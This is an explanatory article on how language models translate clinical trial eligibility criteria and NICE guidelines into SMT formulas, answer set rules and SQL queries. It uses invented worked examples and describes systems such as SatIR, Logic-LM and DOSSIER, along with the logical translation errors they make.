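# Language models as translators of clinical text into formal logic: how they fail and how their output is checked

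## From clinical sentence to logical formula: the basic ideas

Semantic parsing, or formalisation, translates a natural-language sentence into a formula that a machine can execute. In medicine, researchers apply it to clinicians' notes about patients, eligibility criteria for clinical trials, and guidelines for tests and treatments. These texts are full of thresholds, time limits and exceptions, which people normally apply by reading. Once a condition is written as a formula, a program can test it against thousands of patient records and return the same answer every time. Since 2023, researchers have often used large language models, the programs behind chatbots, for the translation and left the reasoning to a solver, a program that uses fixed rules to determine whether a set of formulas can all be true.

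The solver's reasoning is exact, so most of the risk lies in the translation. A formula can be grammatical, and the solver can process it correctly, even if the formula doesn't mean the same thing as the original sentence.

### A criterion and a patient

Take an invented trial with this eligibility criterion:

> Adults aged 18 to 65 with type 2 diabetes diagnosed in the past five years and HbA1c below 9%; exclude severe renal impairment unless on dialysis.

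HbA1c is a blood measure of average glucose over the past few months, and severe renal impairment means the kidneys have lost most of their function. A doctor's note, also invented and dated 2026, describes a possible participant: "58-year-old man, T2DM diagnosed 2023, HbA1c 65 mmol/mol, possible neuropathy, father on dialysis". T2DM stands for type 2 diabetes mellitus.

The correct formula for the criterion is:

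```
age ≥ 18  ∧  age ≤ 65
∧  type 2 diabetes diagnosed within the past 5 years
∧  HbA1c < 9.0%
∧  ¬(severe renal impairment ∧ ¬on dialysis)
```

The formula above contains six atoms. An atom is the smallest checkable statement in a formula, such as "HbA1c < 9.0%". *SatIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a system that matches patients to trials, builds each atom from a variable, a comparison sign and a target value. Examples include a current HbA1c below 7.0 and a variable for type 2 diabetes "within5y" that must equal true. The label "within5y" doesn't specify whether the patient had the disease or was diagnosed with it in that period. A man diagnosed in 2010 has had type 2 diabetes within the past five years but was not diagnosed in that period, so the atom in the formula above has to concern the date of diagnosis.

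Connectives join atoms into larger statements: ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". The exclusion is the hardest part of the criterion to translate, because it contains an exception inside a negation. Four kinds of patient are possible:

| Severe renal impairment | On dialysis | ¬(severe renal impairment ∧ ¬on dialysis) |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | true: may enter |
| no | yes | true: may enter |
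| yes | yes | true: may enter |
| yes | no | false: excluded |

Two other formulas give the same column of results: "¬severe renal impairment ∨ on dialysis" and "severe renal impairment → on dialysis". All three are correct translations, but a checker that compared formulas letter by letter would reject two of them.

Quantifiers state how many things a claim covers. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one". Written out in full, the diabetes atom for a patient p becomes:

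```
∃d ( DiagnosisOf(p, d) ∧ Type2Diabetes(d) ∧ yearsSince(d) ≤ 5 )
```

In words, there is some diagnosis d that belongs to patient p, concerns type 2 diabetes and is no more than five years old. Logic with quantifiers of this kind is first-order logic. Including p makes it possible to distinguish the patient from other people, so "father on dialysis" becomes OnDialysis(father(p)), which is a different atom from OnDialysis(p). Zhou and colleagues, like many designers of trial-matching systems, leave p out and write a separate set of facts for each patient. This makes the formulas simpler, but a variable named just "on dialysis" doesn't show whose dialysis it is.

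### What a solver returns

A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes it true. An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") decides whether formulas over truth values and numbers can all hold together. The best known is Z3, which Microsoft developed. Its input for the criterion and the note looks like this:

```
(declare-const age Int)
(declare-const t2d_diagnosed_within_5y Bool)
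(declare-const hba1c_percent Real)
(declare-const severe_renal_impairment Bool)
(declare-const on_dialysis Bool)

; the criterion
(assert (and (>= age 18) (<= age 65)))
(assert t2d_diagnosed_within_5y)
(assert (< hba1c_percent 9.0))
(assert (not (and severe_renal_impairment (not on_dialysis))))

; the note
(assert (= age 58))
(assert t2d_diagnosed_within_5y)
(assert (= hba1c_percent 8.1))

(check-sat)
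```

The first five lines declare the variables and their types (whole number, real number, or true/false). Each "assert" line adds a statement that must hold. Z3 returns "sat" here because values exist that make every statement true, and it can also return one such set of values on request. If the man were 70, it would return "unsat", since no number is both equal to 70 and at most 65. A solver may also return "unknown" when a formula is too hard for its methods.

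Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification*, define eligibility in this way. They count a patient as eligible if F, the facts about the patient, and L, the trial's constraints, are satisfiable together. Equivalently, a patient is ineligible if F and L together entail a contradiction. A set of statements entails another statement if that statement is true in every situation where the whole set is true. For example, "age = 58" entails "age ≥ 18".

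A "sat" result shows only that the patient could meet the criterion, given the facts in the note. The note contains nothing about the patient's own kidneys, so Z3 can satisfy the criterion by setting severe renal impairment to false. Qu and colleagues warn that variables without a value can lead Z3 to overestimate eligibility for this reason. A stricter test asks whether the note entails the criterion. A programmer asserts the facts from the note together with the negation of the criterion, and "unsat" would mean that every patient who fits the note meets the criterion. For this note, Z3 returns "sat" with a witness, a concrete assignment that violates the criterion, in which severe renal impairment is true and on dialysis is false. So the man may be eligible, but the note does not establish that he is. What a system should conclude from a missing fact is a policy choice that logic alone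 cannot settle.

### Concepts and the "is a kind of" relation

The solver Z3 contains no medical knowledge, so it treats "T2DM" and "type 2 diabetes" as unrelated names unless somebody connects them. An ontology, which is a controlled vocabulary of concepts with defined relations between them, makes those connections. The most important one here is SNOMED CT, which has over 350,000 concepts and about three million relationships, according to Zhou and colleagues. Each concept has its own code, so "T2DM", "type 2 diabetes" and "type II diabetes mellitus" can all point to one entry.

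The most useful relation for matching is subsumption, or "is a kind of". Acute appendicitis is a kind of appendicitis, so appendicitis subsumes acute appendicitis. If a trial requires appendicitis and the record contains acute appendicitis, the patient qualifies even though the words differ. In logic the relation is a rule with a quantifier:

```
∀p ( AcuteAppendicitis(p) → Appendicitis(p) )
```

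The rule runs in one direction only. A record of plain "appendicitis" does not establish that the disease was acute.

Zhou and colleagues add rules of this kind to the constraints for each patient. Omitting them does the most harm in exclusions. Suppose a trial excludes appendicitis and the record contains acute appendicitis. Without the rule, the solver can set "appendicitis" to false while "acute appendicitis" is true, and it returns "sat" for a patient whom the trial excludes. With the rule, the two assertions contradict each other and the solver returns "unsat". Zhou and colleagues extend the idea to time windows, where an event within a narrower window also falls within a wider one. Someone diagnosed in 2023 received the diagnosis at most four years before a note written in 2026, and therefore within the past five.

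### Extracting, normalising and composing

Getting from the sentence to the formula involves three tasks. Extraction finds the relevant facts in the text, together with whom they concern and how certain they are. Normalisation replaces varied wording, units and dates with one standard form. Composition joins the resulting atoms with the right connectives. The first two tasks, applied to the note, give:

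| Words in the note | Extracted | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 58-year-old man | age 58, male | age = 58 |
| T2DM diagnosed 2023 | diagnosis of T2DM, year 2023 | type 2 diabetes, diagnosed at most 4 years ago |
| HbA1c 65 mmol/mol | HbA1c, 65, mmol/mol | HbA1c ≈ 8.1% |
| possible neuropathy | neuropathy, uncertain | no matching atom in the criterion |
| father on dialysis | dialysis, of the father | no atom about the patient |

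Composition is easy for the note, because its facts only need to be joined with "and". It is the main difficulty in the criterion, because "unless" must be put in the right place inside the negation.

Each task can fail while the others succeed. If extraction misses the word "father", it wrongly records the patient as being on dialysis. If normalisation leaves the HbA1c value as 65, the solver compares 65 with 9.0 and rejects a man whose result is under the limit. If composition omits the exception, the formula wrongly excludes every patient on dialysis for severe renal impairment from the trial.

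Several teams build their software along these lines, partly so that people can find where an error arose. *Combining human and machine intelligence for clinical trial eligibility querying* (Fang, Idnay and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that recognises medical terms, maps them to standard concepts, works out which terms a negation covers and normalises dates and values before it writes a database query. Users can correct the terms and concepts before the query runs. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) have a language model list the medical entities in guidelines from England's health-guidance institute, then the relations between them, and then the rules. People can inspect each intermediate result.

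### Grammar, concepts and meaning

A formula can be right or wrong in three ways. It parses if it follows the grammar of the formal language, so that, for example, its brackets match and no line compares a true/false variable with a number. It uses valid concepts if every code in it exists in the intended edition of the ontology, is still active and appears in a permitted role. It is faithful if it means what the source text means, with nothing added, dropped or altered.

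A formula can have the first two properties and still be unfaithful. If the exclusion is written with one "not" missing, as ¬(severe renal impairment ∧ on dialysis), it parses and both concepts are real, but it turns away the patients for whom the trial makes an exception and admits the ones who should be excluded. If the age limits are joined by "or", as in age ≥ 18 ∨ age ≤ 65, every number satisfies the formula, so it filters out nobody. *Divide and Translate* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows a language model making this kind of error on a puzzle in which visitors tour a Sales division on two days in a row and never on any other day. The model translated the part about the two days correctly, but its formula for the rest was true in all circumstances and so imposed no restriction.

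*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) measured grammar and meaning separately on general reasoning puzzles. Language models translated each puzzle for a solver, and the study counted how many translations ran and how many of those gave the right answer. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, 79.9% of the formulas from OpenAI's GPT-4 ran, and 80.4% of those led to the right answer. When the model revised its formulas using the solver's error messages, the share that ran rose to 85.8%, but accuracy among them was almost unchanged at 79.9%. On questions from the US law school admission test, the share that ran rose from 32.6% to 39.8%, while accuracy slipped from 60.0% to 58.8%. Error messages can reveal a missing bracket, but a formula with a missing "not" can still run without producing an error. Even these accuracy figures measure meaning only indirectly, since a wrong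 formula sometimes yields the right option on a multiple-choice question.

According to Pan and colleagues, the solver's reasoning is sound "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Z3 receives only the formula, not the English sentence, so it can guarantee only what follows from the formula.

No program can compare an English sentence directly with a formula in the way that Z3 compares two formulas. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes a criterion of equivalence from a validation criterion. The criterion of equivalence defines when a sentence and a formula have the same meaning, and the validation criterion is a test that a computer can run but that only approximates equivalence. A formula may pass the test and still be unfaithful to the sentence, and how often that happens depends on the test.

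### From hand-written rules to language models

People wrote executable medical logic by hand for decades before language models existed. In Arden Syntax, each module holds the logic for one medical decision, such as when to warn physicians that a patient has new or worsening kidney failure. The standards body ASTM adopted the language in 1992, and HL7, an organisation for health-data standards, took it over in 1998. PROforma and GLIF describe networks of decisions and actions that unfold over time. *Comparing computer-interpretable guideline models* (2003) reports how the groups behind six network languages, including these two, encoded portions of the same two guidelines. They found consensus on how to write expressions and organise plans, but differed over how to model decisions and goals. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* (Sutton, Taylor and Earle,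 2006) describes the use of PROforma in a system that helps pharmacists monitor high blood pressure. PROforma could express the clinical reasoning, but it was awkward enough to read and write that the team first drew the guideline as diagrams and then translated them. The team's discussions also exposed ambiguities in the guideline that needed further clinical input. Gupta and colleagues describe all three languages as requiring extensive manual work, and *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies* reports that they have had very little practical use, largely because the guideline models did not fit the way hospitals store patient data.

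Automatic translation of clinical text into logic began with trial eligibility criteria. Lonsdale, Tustison and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing clinical trial eligibility with logic expression queries*, ran a grammar-based parser on 100 trials and obtained 1,545 criteria from the 85 it could process. The system produced 520 queries, of which 140 were completely correct, about one for every eleven criteria. It also misread "PCP", a type of pneumonia in the trial, as the drug phencyclidine. Later tools did much better on narrow tasks. Fang and colleagues' system normalised 96.6% of numerical values correctly, compared with 60.1% for its predecessor, on a test set that excluded expressions its target format could not represent. In 2023, Pan and colleagues' Logic-LM paired a language model as translator with several solvers, including Z3, and Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, did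 the same with Prover9, a theorem prover for first-order logic. LINC translates each problem ten times and takes the majority answer. With GPT-4 it reached 98.3% on ProofWriter, a set of short machine-generated sentences, but only 72.5% on FOLIO, where the same model reasoning step by step in English scored 75.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The prover was the same in both tests, but FOLIO's expert-written sentences were harder to translate. Neither team used clinical text, which also has abbreviations, units and missing facts.

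## How a language model builds the formula

The most direct way to formalise a criterion is to give a language model the text and ask for the whole formula at once. Zhou and colleagues tried this while building SatIR at Stanford and found it unreliable. The model declared the same variable inconsistently, dropped qualifying words or attached them to the wrong concept, and turned exclusions into requirements. They don't report how often these errors occurred. A typical trial needs about 360 lines of code, and a single error can change who is eligible.

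SatIR therefore works in stages. It rewrites the text, links the medical phrases to SNOMED CT, and then writes the SMT program one requirement at a time. In the 2026 experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (April 2025) did this work, and the newer GPT-5 repaired the finished programs.

### The parts of an atom

Most SatIR variables have three parts: a relation, a medical concept and an optional qualifier. Applied to the invented criterion, the scheme gives:

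| Part of the criterion | Relation | Concept | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| aged 18 to 65 | age value recorded | none | now, in years |
| type 2 diabetes | has diagnosis of | type 2 diabetes | at any time in the past |
| HbA1c below 9% | value recorded | haemoglobin A1c | now, in per cent |
| severe renal impairment | has finding of | renal impairment | now |
| on dialysis | is undergoing | dialysis | now |

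The relations come from a short fixed list. Five concern conditions: a diagnosis, a finding, symptoms, clinical signs or a suspicion of something. Others cover procedures, measurements, drugs, exposures, and facts such as age and pregnancy. The main qualifiers are a timeframe, a test outcome (positive, negative, normal or abnormal) and a unit. Zhou and colleagues keep the list small so that the model writes the same fact the same way each time. The choice of relation also affects the reasoning, because in SatIR a diagnosis implies a finding but not the reverse.

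Two details of the criterion don't fit the table. The table has a timeframe for "in the past 5 years", but attached to a diagnosis it has the same ambiguity as the label "within5y". The word "severe" is not a timeframe, an outcome or a unit. SatIR puts such details in extra fields after a double @ sign, as in `renal_impairment_now@@severe`, and adds a rule that the qualified variable implies the plain one.

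That rule works for words that narrow a concept, since severe renal impairment is a kind of renal impairment, but it fails for words that cancel the concept. Zhou and colleagues show the parser's output for a study in which healthy adults swallow a bacterium that causes diarrhoea and must first test negative for hepatitis B. The parser wrote this requirement as a finding of hepatitis B with the extra field "determined_by_negative_serologies", and the program asserts that this variable is true. Together with the rule, that assertion requires every healthy volunteer to have hepatitis B.

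Some requirements have no suitable relation or concept. For these, SatIR creates a non-canonical variable, which has a name, such as `HasAdequateSocialSupportForFollowUp`, and a free-text description. This preserves the requirement, but the solver can only set the variable to true or false, and the variable has no link to SNOMED CT. The bacterium study also excludes anyone with factors that, in the investigator's opinion, would interfere with its objectives. An SMT variable can represent that opinion, but no formula can determine what it would be.

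### Rewriting the criterion

Many trials have several cohorts with different entry rules, so SatIR first makes a separate list of requirements for each. The invented trial has one cohort. The model then turns each requirement into a standard sentence that makes sense without the section heading above it:

- To be included, the patient must be aged 18 to 65, have type 2 diabetes diagnosed in the past five years and have HbA1c below 9%.
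- The patient is excluded if the patient has severe renal impairment, unless the patient is on dialysis.

An exclusion must be negated to become a condition that eligible patients meet. Zhou and colleagues describe this negation as part of the rewriting, but in the program they print, the exclusion sentences still contain the word "excluded", and the code negates them with a "not" at the start of each assertion. The negation must happen exactly once, because if the sentence and the code both negate the exclusion, the two negations cancel and the formula requires the condition that the trial forbids.

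Next, the model writes each medical term as an unbroken phrase. The bacterium study excludes people with "renal or hepatic disease", which the model changes to "renal disease or hepatic disease" so that each term can be looked up. In the invented criterion, it would also expand "HbA1c" to "haemoglobin A1c".

The next step makes "and", "or" and the order of operations explicit. The invented exclusion becomes "(severe renal impairment) AND NOT (on dialysis)". Sometimes the parser must also decide whether a list is complete. The bacterium study excludes chronic illness "(i.e., renal or hepatic disease, hypertension, ...)". Strictly, "i.e." introduces a complete list, but the parser treated the diseases as examples. In its formula, each listed disease implies chronic illness, and other chronic illnesses also exclude a patient. A person with chronic asthma is therefore excluded, but would not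 be under the strict reading. For inflammatory bowel disease, followed in the text by "(Crohn's and ulcerative colitis)", the parser treated the list as complete and wrote an equivalence.

The model then splits the text into self-contained sentences. The inclusion sentence becomes four, covering the lower age limit, the upper age limit, the diabetes diagnosis and HbA1c. The exclusion has to stay whole, because splitting it into "no severe renal impairment" and "not on dialysis" would bar anyone with severe renal impairment and anyone on dialysis, including the dialysis patients whom the trial accepts.

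Finally, the model sorts the requirements into three groups for the first screening. Some must have support in the patient's notes, such as the age limits in the bacterium study. Others are things almost any patient can do, such as signing a consent form. The rest may be unknown and count against the patient only if the notes contradict them. Laboratory thresholds often belong to this last group, so a missing HbA1c value would not necessarily remove the invented trial from a patient's results.

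### Linking phrases to SNOMED CT

The linking stage starts by collecting as many medical phrases as possible, even overlapping ones. From the invented criterion it might take both "type 2 diabetes" and "diabetes", and both "severe renal impairment" and "renal impairment". For each phrase, SatIR retrieves several candidate concepts from SNOMED CT. The model accepts a candidate only if it means exactly what the phrase means in that sentence. Among overlapping phrases it keeps the most specific acceptable concept, so "type 2 diabetes" replaces "diabetes". If no concept exactly matches "severe renal impairment", the parser can link "renal impairment" and keep "severe" as an extra field.

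*Constraint Semantic Parsing*, a page on SatIR's website, illustrates why linking helps with the example of a patient who has "renal stones" and a trial for "renal lithiasis", another name for the same condition. Zhou and colleagues would rather leave a phrase unlinked than give it a slightly wrong link, because a wrong link puts a definite but false statement into the program. An unlinked phrase can still become a non-canonical variable.

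Three annotators compared the input and output of each module with the correct result:

| Module | Trials | Requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting requirements | 11 | 104 | 100% accuracy |
| Expanding medical phrases | 14 | 152 | 100% precision, 94.4% recall |
| Making logic explicit | 14 | 120 | 100% precision, 94.5% recall |
| Splitting into sentences | 14 | 120 | 98.0% precision, 92.5% recall |
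| Assigning screening roles | 13 | 460 | 92.0% accuracy |
| Linking to SNOMED CT | 13 | 82 | 100% precision, 96.5% recall |

Precision is normally the share of a system's outputs that are right, and recall is the share of the needed outputs that it produced. For the phrase and logic modules, the annotators counted a necessary edit that the model got wrong as a missed edit. These errors lowered recall but not precision, so 100% precision means only that the model made no unnecessary edits. Zhou and colleagues point out that later modules can repair earlier omissions because they also see the surrounding text. The samples are small, and the figures don't cover the step that writes the SMT code.

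### Writing the program one requirement at a time

For each requirement, the model first looks for variables from earlier in the program that it can reuse. If two criteria mention dialysis, both should use the same variable. It then decides which qualifiers belong to which concept. In "steroid-induced osteonecrosis of the jaw", both "steroid-induced" and "of the jaw" modify osteonecrosis (the death of bone tissue). If the model used three unconnected variables instead, a patient with osteonecrosis of the hip and an unrelated jaw problem could match. After creating any new variables, the model writes the SMT code for that requirement alone. SatIR checks each fragment before adding it and discards it if a check fails, so a mistake in one requirement does not affect the others.

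Written in the style of the published program, the invented criterion looks like this:

```
; inclusion program
(declare-const patient_age_value_recorded_now_in_years Real)
(assert (! (>= patient_age_value_recorded_now_in_years 18.0)
   :named REQ0_COMPONENT0))
(assert (! (<= patient_age_value_recorded_now_in_years 65.0)
   :named REQ0_COMPONENT1))

(declare-const patient_has_diagnosis_of_type_2_diabetes_inthehistory Bool)
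(declare-const years_since_type_2_diabetes_diagnosis Real)
(assert (! patient_has_diagnosis_of_type_2_diabetes_inthehistory
   :named REQ1_COMPONENT0))
(assert (! (<= years_since_type_2_diabetes_diagnosis 5.0)
   :named REQ1_COMPONENT1))

(declare-const patient_hemoglobin_a1c_value_recorded_now_withunit_percent Real)
(assert (! (< patient_hemoglobin_a1c_value_recorded_now_withunit_percent 9.0)
   :named REQ2_COMPONENT0))

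; exclusion program
(declare-const patient_has_finding_of_renal_impairment_now Bool)
(declare-const patient_has_finding_of_renal_impairment_now@@severe Bool)
(declare-const patient_is_undergoing_dialysis_now Bool)
(assert (! (=> patient_has_finding_of_renal_impairment_now@@severe
               patient_has_finding_of_renal_impairment_now)
   :named REQ0_AUXILIARY0))
(assert (! (not (and patient_has_finding_of_renal_impairment_now@@severe
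                     (not patient_is_undergoing_dialysis_now)))
   :named REQ0_COMPONENT0))
```

The symbol "=>" means "implies". The labels after ":named" connect each assertion to its requirement, so a person can trace a contradiction back to the sentence that caused it. The variable for the years since diagnosis is non-canonical. It is based on the published program, where the model created a new variable for the number of days between screening and admission.

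GPT-5 then reviews the finished programs in several passes. The first, more general pass deals with formulas that are too strict. Suppose a trial requires a current blood clot and excludes deep vein thrombosis in the preceding three years. A literal formula could exclude every patient whose current clot is a deep vein thrombosis, so GPT-5 restricts the exclusion to previous episodes. Separate later passes look for exclusions with reversed polarity, wrongly grouped conditions, and requirements that the program omits or weakens. The repairs can introduce problems. GPT-5 may add a field for a suspected condition while keeping the rule that the qualified variable implies the plain one. If it did this with the invented note's "possible neuropathy", the formula would treat the neuropathy as established.

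The program for the bacterium study contains at least two more errors. The study excludes people who cannot stay in the research unit for up to eight days. The parser created a variable for patients who can stay and then put "not" in front of it, so the formula rejects everyone who can stay. The study also defines "postmenopausal" as having had no periods for at least a year, to explain which women cannot become pregnant. The parser turned this definition into an entry requirement. Because the upper age limit is 40, the formula admits almost nobody.

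### Reading the patient's note

A patient's note mostly contains facts rather than rules, so the patient-side parser doesn't build a full formula. It breaks the note into facts, each linked to its source text, and expands abbreviations such as "T2DM". It then maps the terms to SNOMED CT and writes one atom per fact, using the same relations as the trial side. In the invented note, "58-year-old" becomes a number, "T2DM diagnosed 2023" becomes a diagnosis, and "possible neuropathy" becomes a suspicion. The phrase "father on dialysis" is harder because every relation for conditions and procedures describes the patient. The parser has to record it as family history or leave it out.

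Notes are often vague about time, so SatIR gives each fact two windows, measured in hours before or after the note. The fact definitely holds during one window and may hold during the other. If the doctor wrote the invented note on 1 July 2026, the diabetes may have begun as early as 1 January 2023, 30,648 hours earlier. It had certainly begun by the end of that year, 21,888 hours before the note.

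For inclusion criteria, SatIR checks whether the required period overlaps the window in which the fact may hold. For exclusion criteria, it uses the window in which the fact definitely holds. If a trial excluded people who already had diabetes on 1 July 2023, this man would remain a candidate, because he could have been diagnosed later that year. Both rules favour keeping a patient in when the dates are uncertain.

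These windows describe how long a condition lasts, so the invented criterion still needs the date of diagnosis as a separate fact.

### From formulas to database rows

Running an SMT solver on every patient-trial pair would be too slow, so SatIR also stores a simplified version of each formula in a database. It rewrites the formula as a list of clauses that must all be true, where each clause is one atom or several atoms joined by "or". The invented exclusion becomes "not severe renal impairment, or on dialysis".

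Non-canonical variables are described in free text, so database tables can't match them reliably. As SatIR's *Constraint Indexing* explains, the system drops the whole clause when one of its alternatives contains such a variable. Removing only that alternative would make the clause too strict. For example, if the invented clause "not severe renal impairment, or on dialysis" lost its first alternative, the trial would appear to require dialysis for everyone.

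The invented program loses the clause about years since diagnosis, and also the exclusion if "severe" has no concept or standard qualifier. The remaining clauses cover the age limits, a diabetes diagnosis and HbA1c. The database could then return the trial for a man diagnosed in 2010, or for a patient with severe renal impairment who is not on dialysis, and later steps would have to reject the match. Zhou and colleagues prove that the database results still include every match under the full formulas, but their proof does not cover the original text.

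### If-then rules from NICE guidelines

Gupta and colleagues chose a different target language for the NICE guidelines. In their August 2026 study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote rules in answer set programming, a language built around if-then statements:

```
offer("pancreatic protocol CT") :- have("obstructive jaundice").
```

The part after ":-" is the condition, so under this rule a patient whose jaundice comes from a blocked bile duct is offered a CT scan of the pancreas. The team used the sections on diagnosis and staging from guidelines for pancreatic and lung cancer. Each prompt contained six worked examples from the pancreatic guidelines, which the team reused for lung cancer to see whether the method transferred. The team also asked the model to write the rules in a single step from the same examples, and to write them without any examples.

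Without examples, the model didn't produce valid programs. The step-by-step method gave 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer, and the single-step method gave 42 and 59. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original recommendation, using a plain-English version of the rule, and judged most of the step-by-step translations correct. Their agreement, corrected for chance using Cohen's kappa, was 0.716 for the step-by-step rules on both cancers.

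The step-by-step method did better on pancreatic cancer and the single-step method was slightly more accurate on lung cancer, but Gupta and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two. The clearest advantage of the step-by-step method was that it left fewer recommendations untranslated. These results support working in stages less strongly than Zhou and colleagues' experience does. However, Gupta and colleagues used a newer model, and their task was different. Most of their rules encode a single recommendation, while a SatIR program covers a whole trial.

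The most common error was a missing detail. The model wrote `need("surveillance")` without specifying that it was for pancreatic cancer, and sometimes left out words such as "urgent". The clinicians had a category for incomplete rules that were "still clinically effective", so a rule with a missing detail did not necessarily count as incorrect. Invented content was rare. The reviewers found one case in the pancreatic rules, where the model replaced "CT" with "pancreatic protocol CT", a phrase that appeared often in the nearby text.

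To test the rules in use, oncologists wrote 20 descriptions of pancreatic cancer patients. Claude extracted the facts from each description, and a solver applied the rules. On average, 89.4% of the system's recommendations were correct, and it made 76.6% of the recommendations it should have. The F1 score was 82.5%. Most errors came from missing or extra patient facts, not from the rules. The 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the test did not measure how the rest perform.

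Some recommendations don't fit this kind of rule. "Every cancer alliance should have a system of rapid access to PET-CT scanning" concerns the organisation of services, so there is no patient for a rule to apply to. The model also had trouble with sequences of actions. When a guideline recommended a scan before draining the bile duct, the model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate action. Answer set programming can express the order of events given suitable relations, but the model did not do so.

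The rules also treat any fact missing from the program as false when they test for its absence. Gupta and colleagues warn that patient records are often incomplete, so a system needs to distinguish a condition the patient doesn't have from one that nobody recorded.

### SQL queries over patient records

A language model can also turn a criterion into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to check statements about intensive-care patients, such as "patient was given a vasodilator" (a drug that widens blood vessels). The language model, Anthropic's Claude-2, received the statement, codes for the medical terms in it, and the names of the tables and columns, but not the patients' records. The codes came from the Unified Medical Language System, which links many medical vocabularies.

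The query then runs on a database that combines the patient's records with 7.3 million general medical facts. A record may list nitroprusside without identifying it as a vasodilator, and the general facts provide that link. Harder statements require several steps. To check for at least three diastolic blood pressure readings below 60 after the first dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, the query finds the time of that dose and collects the low readings after it. Claude-2 provides the required number, three, separately from the query, and the system counts the rows the query returns.

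Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 4,250 statements, which they generated from 20 templates and the records of 100 hospital admissions. Basic SQL generation reached 55.0% accuracy. The medical facts raised this to 63.1%, and adding the codes for medical terms raised it to 75.1%. The improvement from identifying concepts before writing the query supports SatIR's use of a separate linking stage. About a quarter of the answers were still wrong, but fewer than 3% of the queries failed to run, so most of the wrong answers came from queries that ran normally.

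DOSSIER works only with tables, so it cannot use a fact that appears only in a doctor's written note, such as "possible neuropathy". An ordinary SQL table can store an HbA1c value of 8.1 or leave the field empty, but it has no simple way to record partial knowledge, such as that the value is below 9 or that the patient has one of two types of diabetes. An SMT formula can state either fact directly.

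When a query finds nothing, DOSSIER answers "not enough information". Suppose the model translates the HbA1c condition like this:

```
SELECT * FROM labs
WHERE test = 'HbA1c' AND unit = '%' AND value < 9.0;
```

A patient whose only test value is 9.8% and a patient who never had the test would both produce an empty result, so the system would give the same answer for both, even though the first fails the criterion.

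### Tables of evidence

The simplest target is a table with one row for each statement about the patient. The row gives a value (true, false or unknown) and the words that support it. The logic is propositional, which means that a program treats each statement as a single unit and cannot look inside it. SatIR's patient-side output is similar, with added numbers, qualifiers and time windows. For the invented note, part of such a table would be:

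| Statement | Value | Supporting words |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has type 2 diabetes | true | "T2DM diagnosed 2023" |
| Patient has neuropathy | unknown | "possible neuropathy" |
| Patient has severe renal impairment | unknown | none |
| Patient is on dialysis | unknown | none |

A person can check each row against the note without reading any code. The table cannot express the trial's criterion because it has no "and", "unless" or "if", so another program has to supply those. It can include a condition such as "at least three low readings after the first dose" only if somebody has already made that condition a row. If "renal impairment" and "severe" are in separate rows, nothing in the table connects them.

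The exclusion shows how the four targets differ when the note lacks the relevant facts:

| Target | Form of the exclusion | Result for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| SMT formula | `(not (and severe_renal_impairment (not on_dialysis)))` | satisfiable, so he may be eligible |
| Answer set rule | `excluded :- severe_renal_impairment, not on_dialysis.` | the rule doesn't apply, so he is not excluded |
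| SQL query, read as in DOSSIER | a search for records of severe renal impairment | no rows, so not enough information |
| Evidence table | two separate rows | both unknown, with no decision |

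## Errors in negation, conditions, ranges and attribution

A mistranslation into any of these four formats may not cause an error message. Each wrong version below has matching brackets, consistent types and real medical concepts, but gives the wrong result for some patients. The "or" example comes from the bacterium study, and the others use the invented criterion and note.

| Error | Faithful version | Wrong version | Effect |
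|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope of "unless" | ¬(severe renal impairment ∧ ¬on dialysis) | ¬severe renal impairment ∧ ¬on dialysis | rejects dialysis patients |
| "Or" read as "and" | ¬(renal disease ∨ hepatic disease) | ¬(renal disease ∧ hepatic disease) | admits people with only one of the diseases |
| Dropped bound | age ≥ 18 ∧ age ≤ 65 | age ≥ 18 | admits a 70-year-old |
| Strict sign for a non-strict one | age ≤ 65 | age < 65 | rejects a 65-year-old |
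| Omitted condition | … ∧ HbA1c < 9.0% | no HbA1c atom | admits a patient at 10% |
| Invented condition | no atom about drugs | … ∧ taking metformin | rejects a patient who manages with diet alone |
| Possible finding recorded as certain | suspicion of neuropathy | neuropathy | bars the man from trials that exclude neuropathy |
| Relative's condition given to the patient | OnDialysis(father(p)) | OnDialysis(p) | gives the man an exception meant for dialysis patients |

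The last two rows concern facts about the patient, and the others concern the trial's rules. A mistake in a rule can affect every patient the system compares with that trial, while a mistake about a patient can affect that person's results for many trials.

### Negation and exceptions

A translator that treats the "unless" exception as a second exclusion writes "not severe renal impairment and not on dialysis". This formula rejects a dialysis patient with severe renal impairment, whom the text admits. A translator could also leave the exception out, or lose the "not" in front of "on dialysis". The formulas treat the four kinds of patient as follows:

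| Severe renal impairment | On dialysis | Faithful formula | Exception as second exclusion | Exception left out | Inner "not" lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | admits | admits | admits | admits |
| no | yes | admits | rejects | admits | admits |
| yes | yes | admits | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| yes | no | rejects | rejects | rejects | admits |

All four formulas agree about people with neither condition, who probably make up most applicants to a diabetes trial, so a developer who tests only on typical patients would see no difference. One test patient with severe renal impairment who is on dialysis would expose all three errors.

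The "second exclusion" error can arise even when a model interprets every phrase correctly. Many trial-matching systems judge each criterion separately and then combine the answers. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the combining step in which a patient who meets any exclusion criterion is ineligible, regardless of the inclusion criteria. That works if each exclusion applies on its own. If an earlier step has listed "severe renal impairment" and "on dialysis" as separate exclusions, the rule rejects anyone who meets either one.

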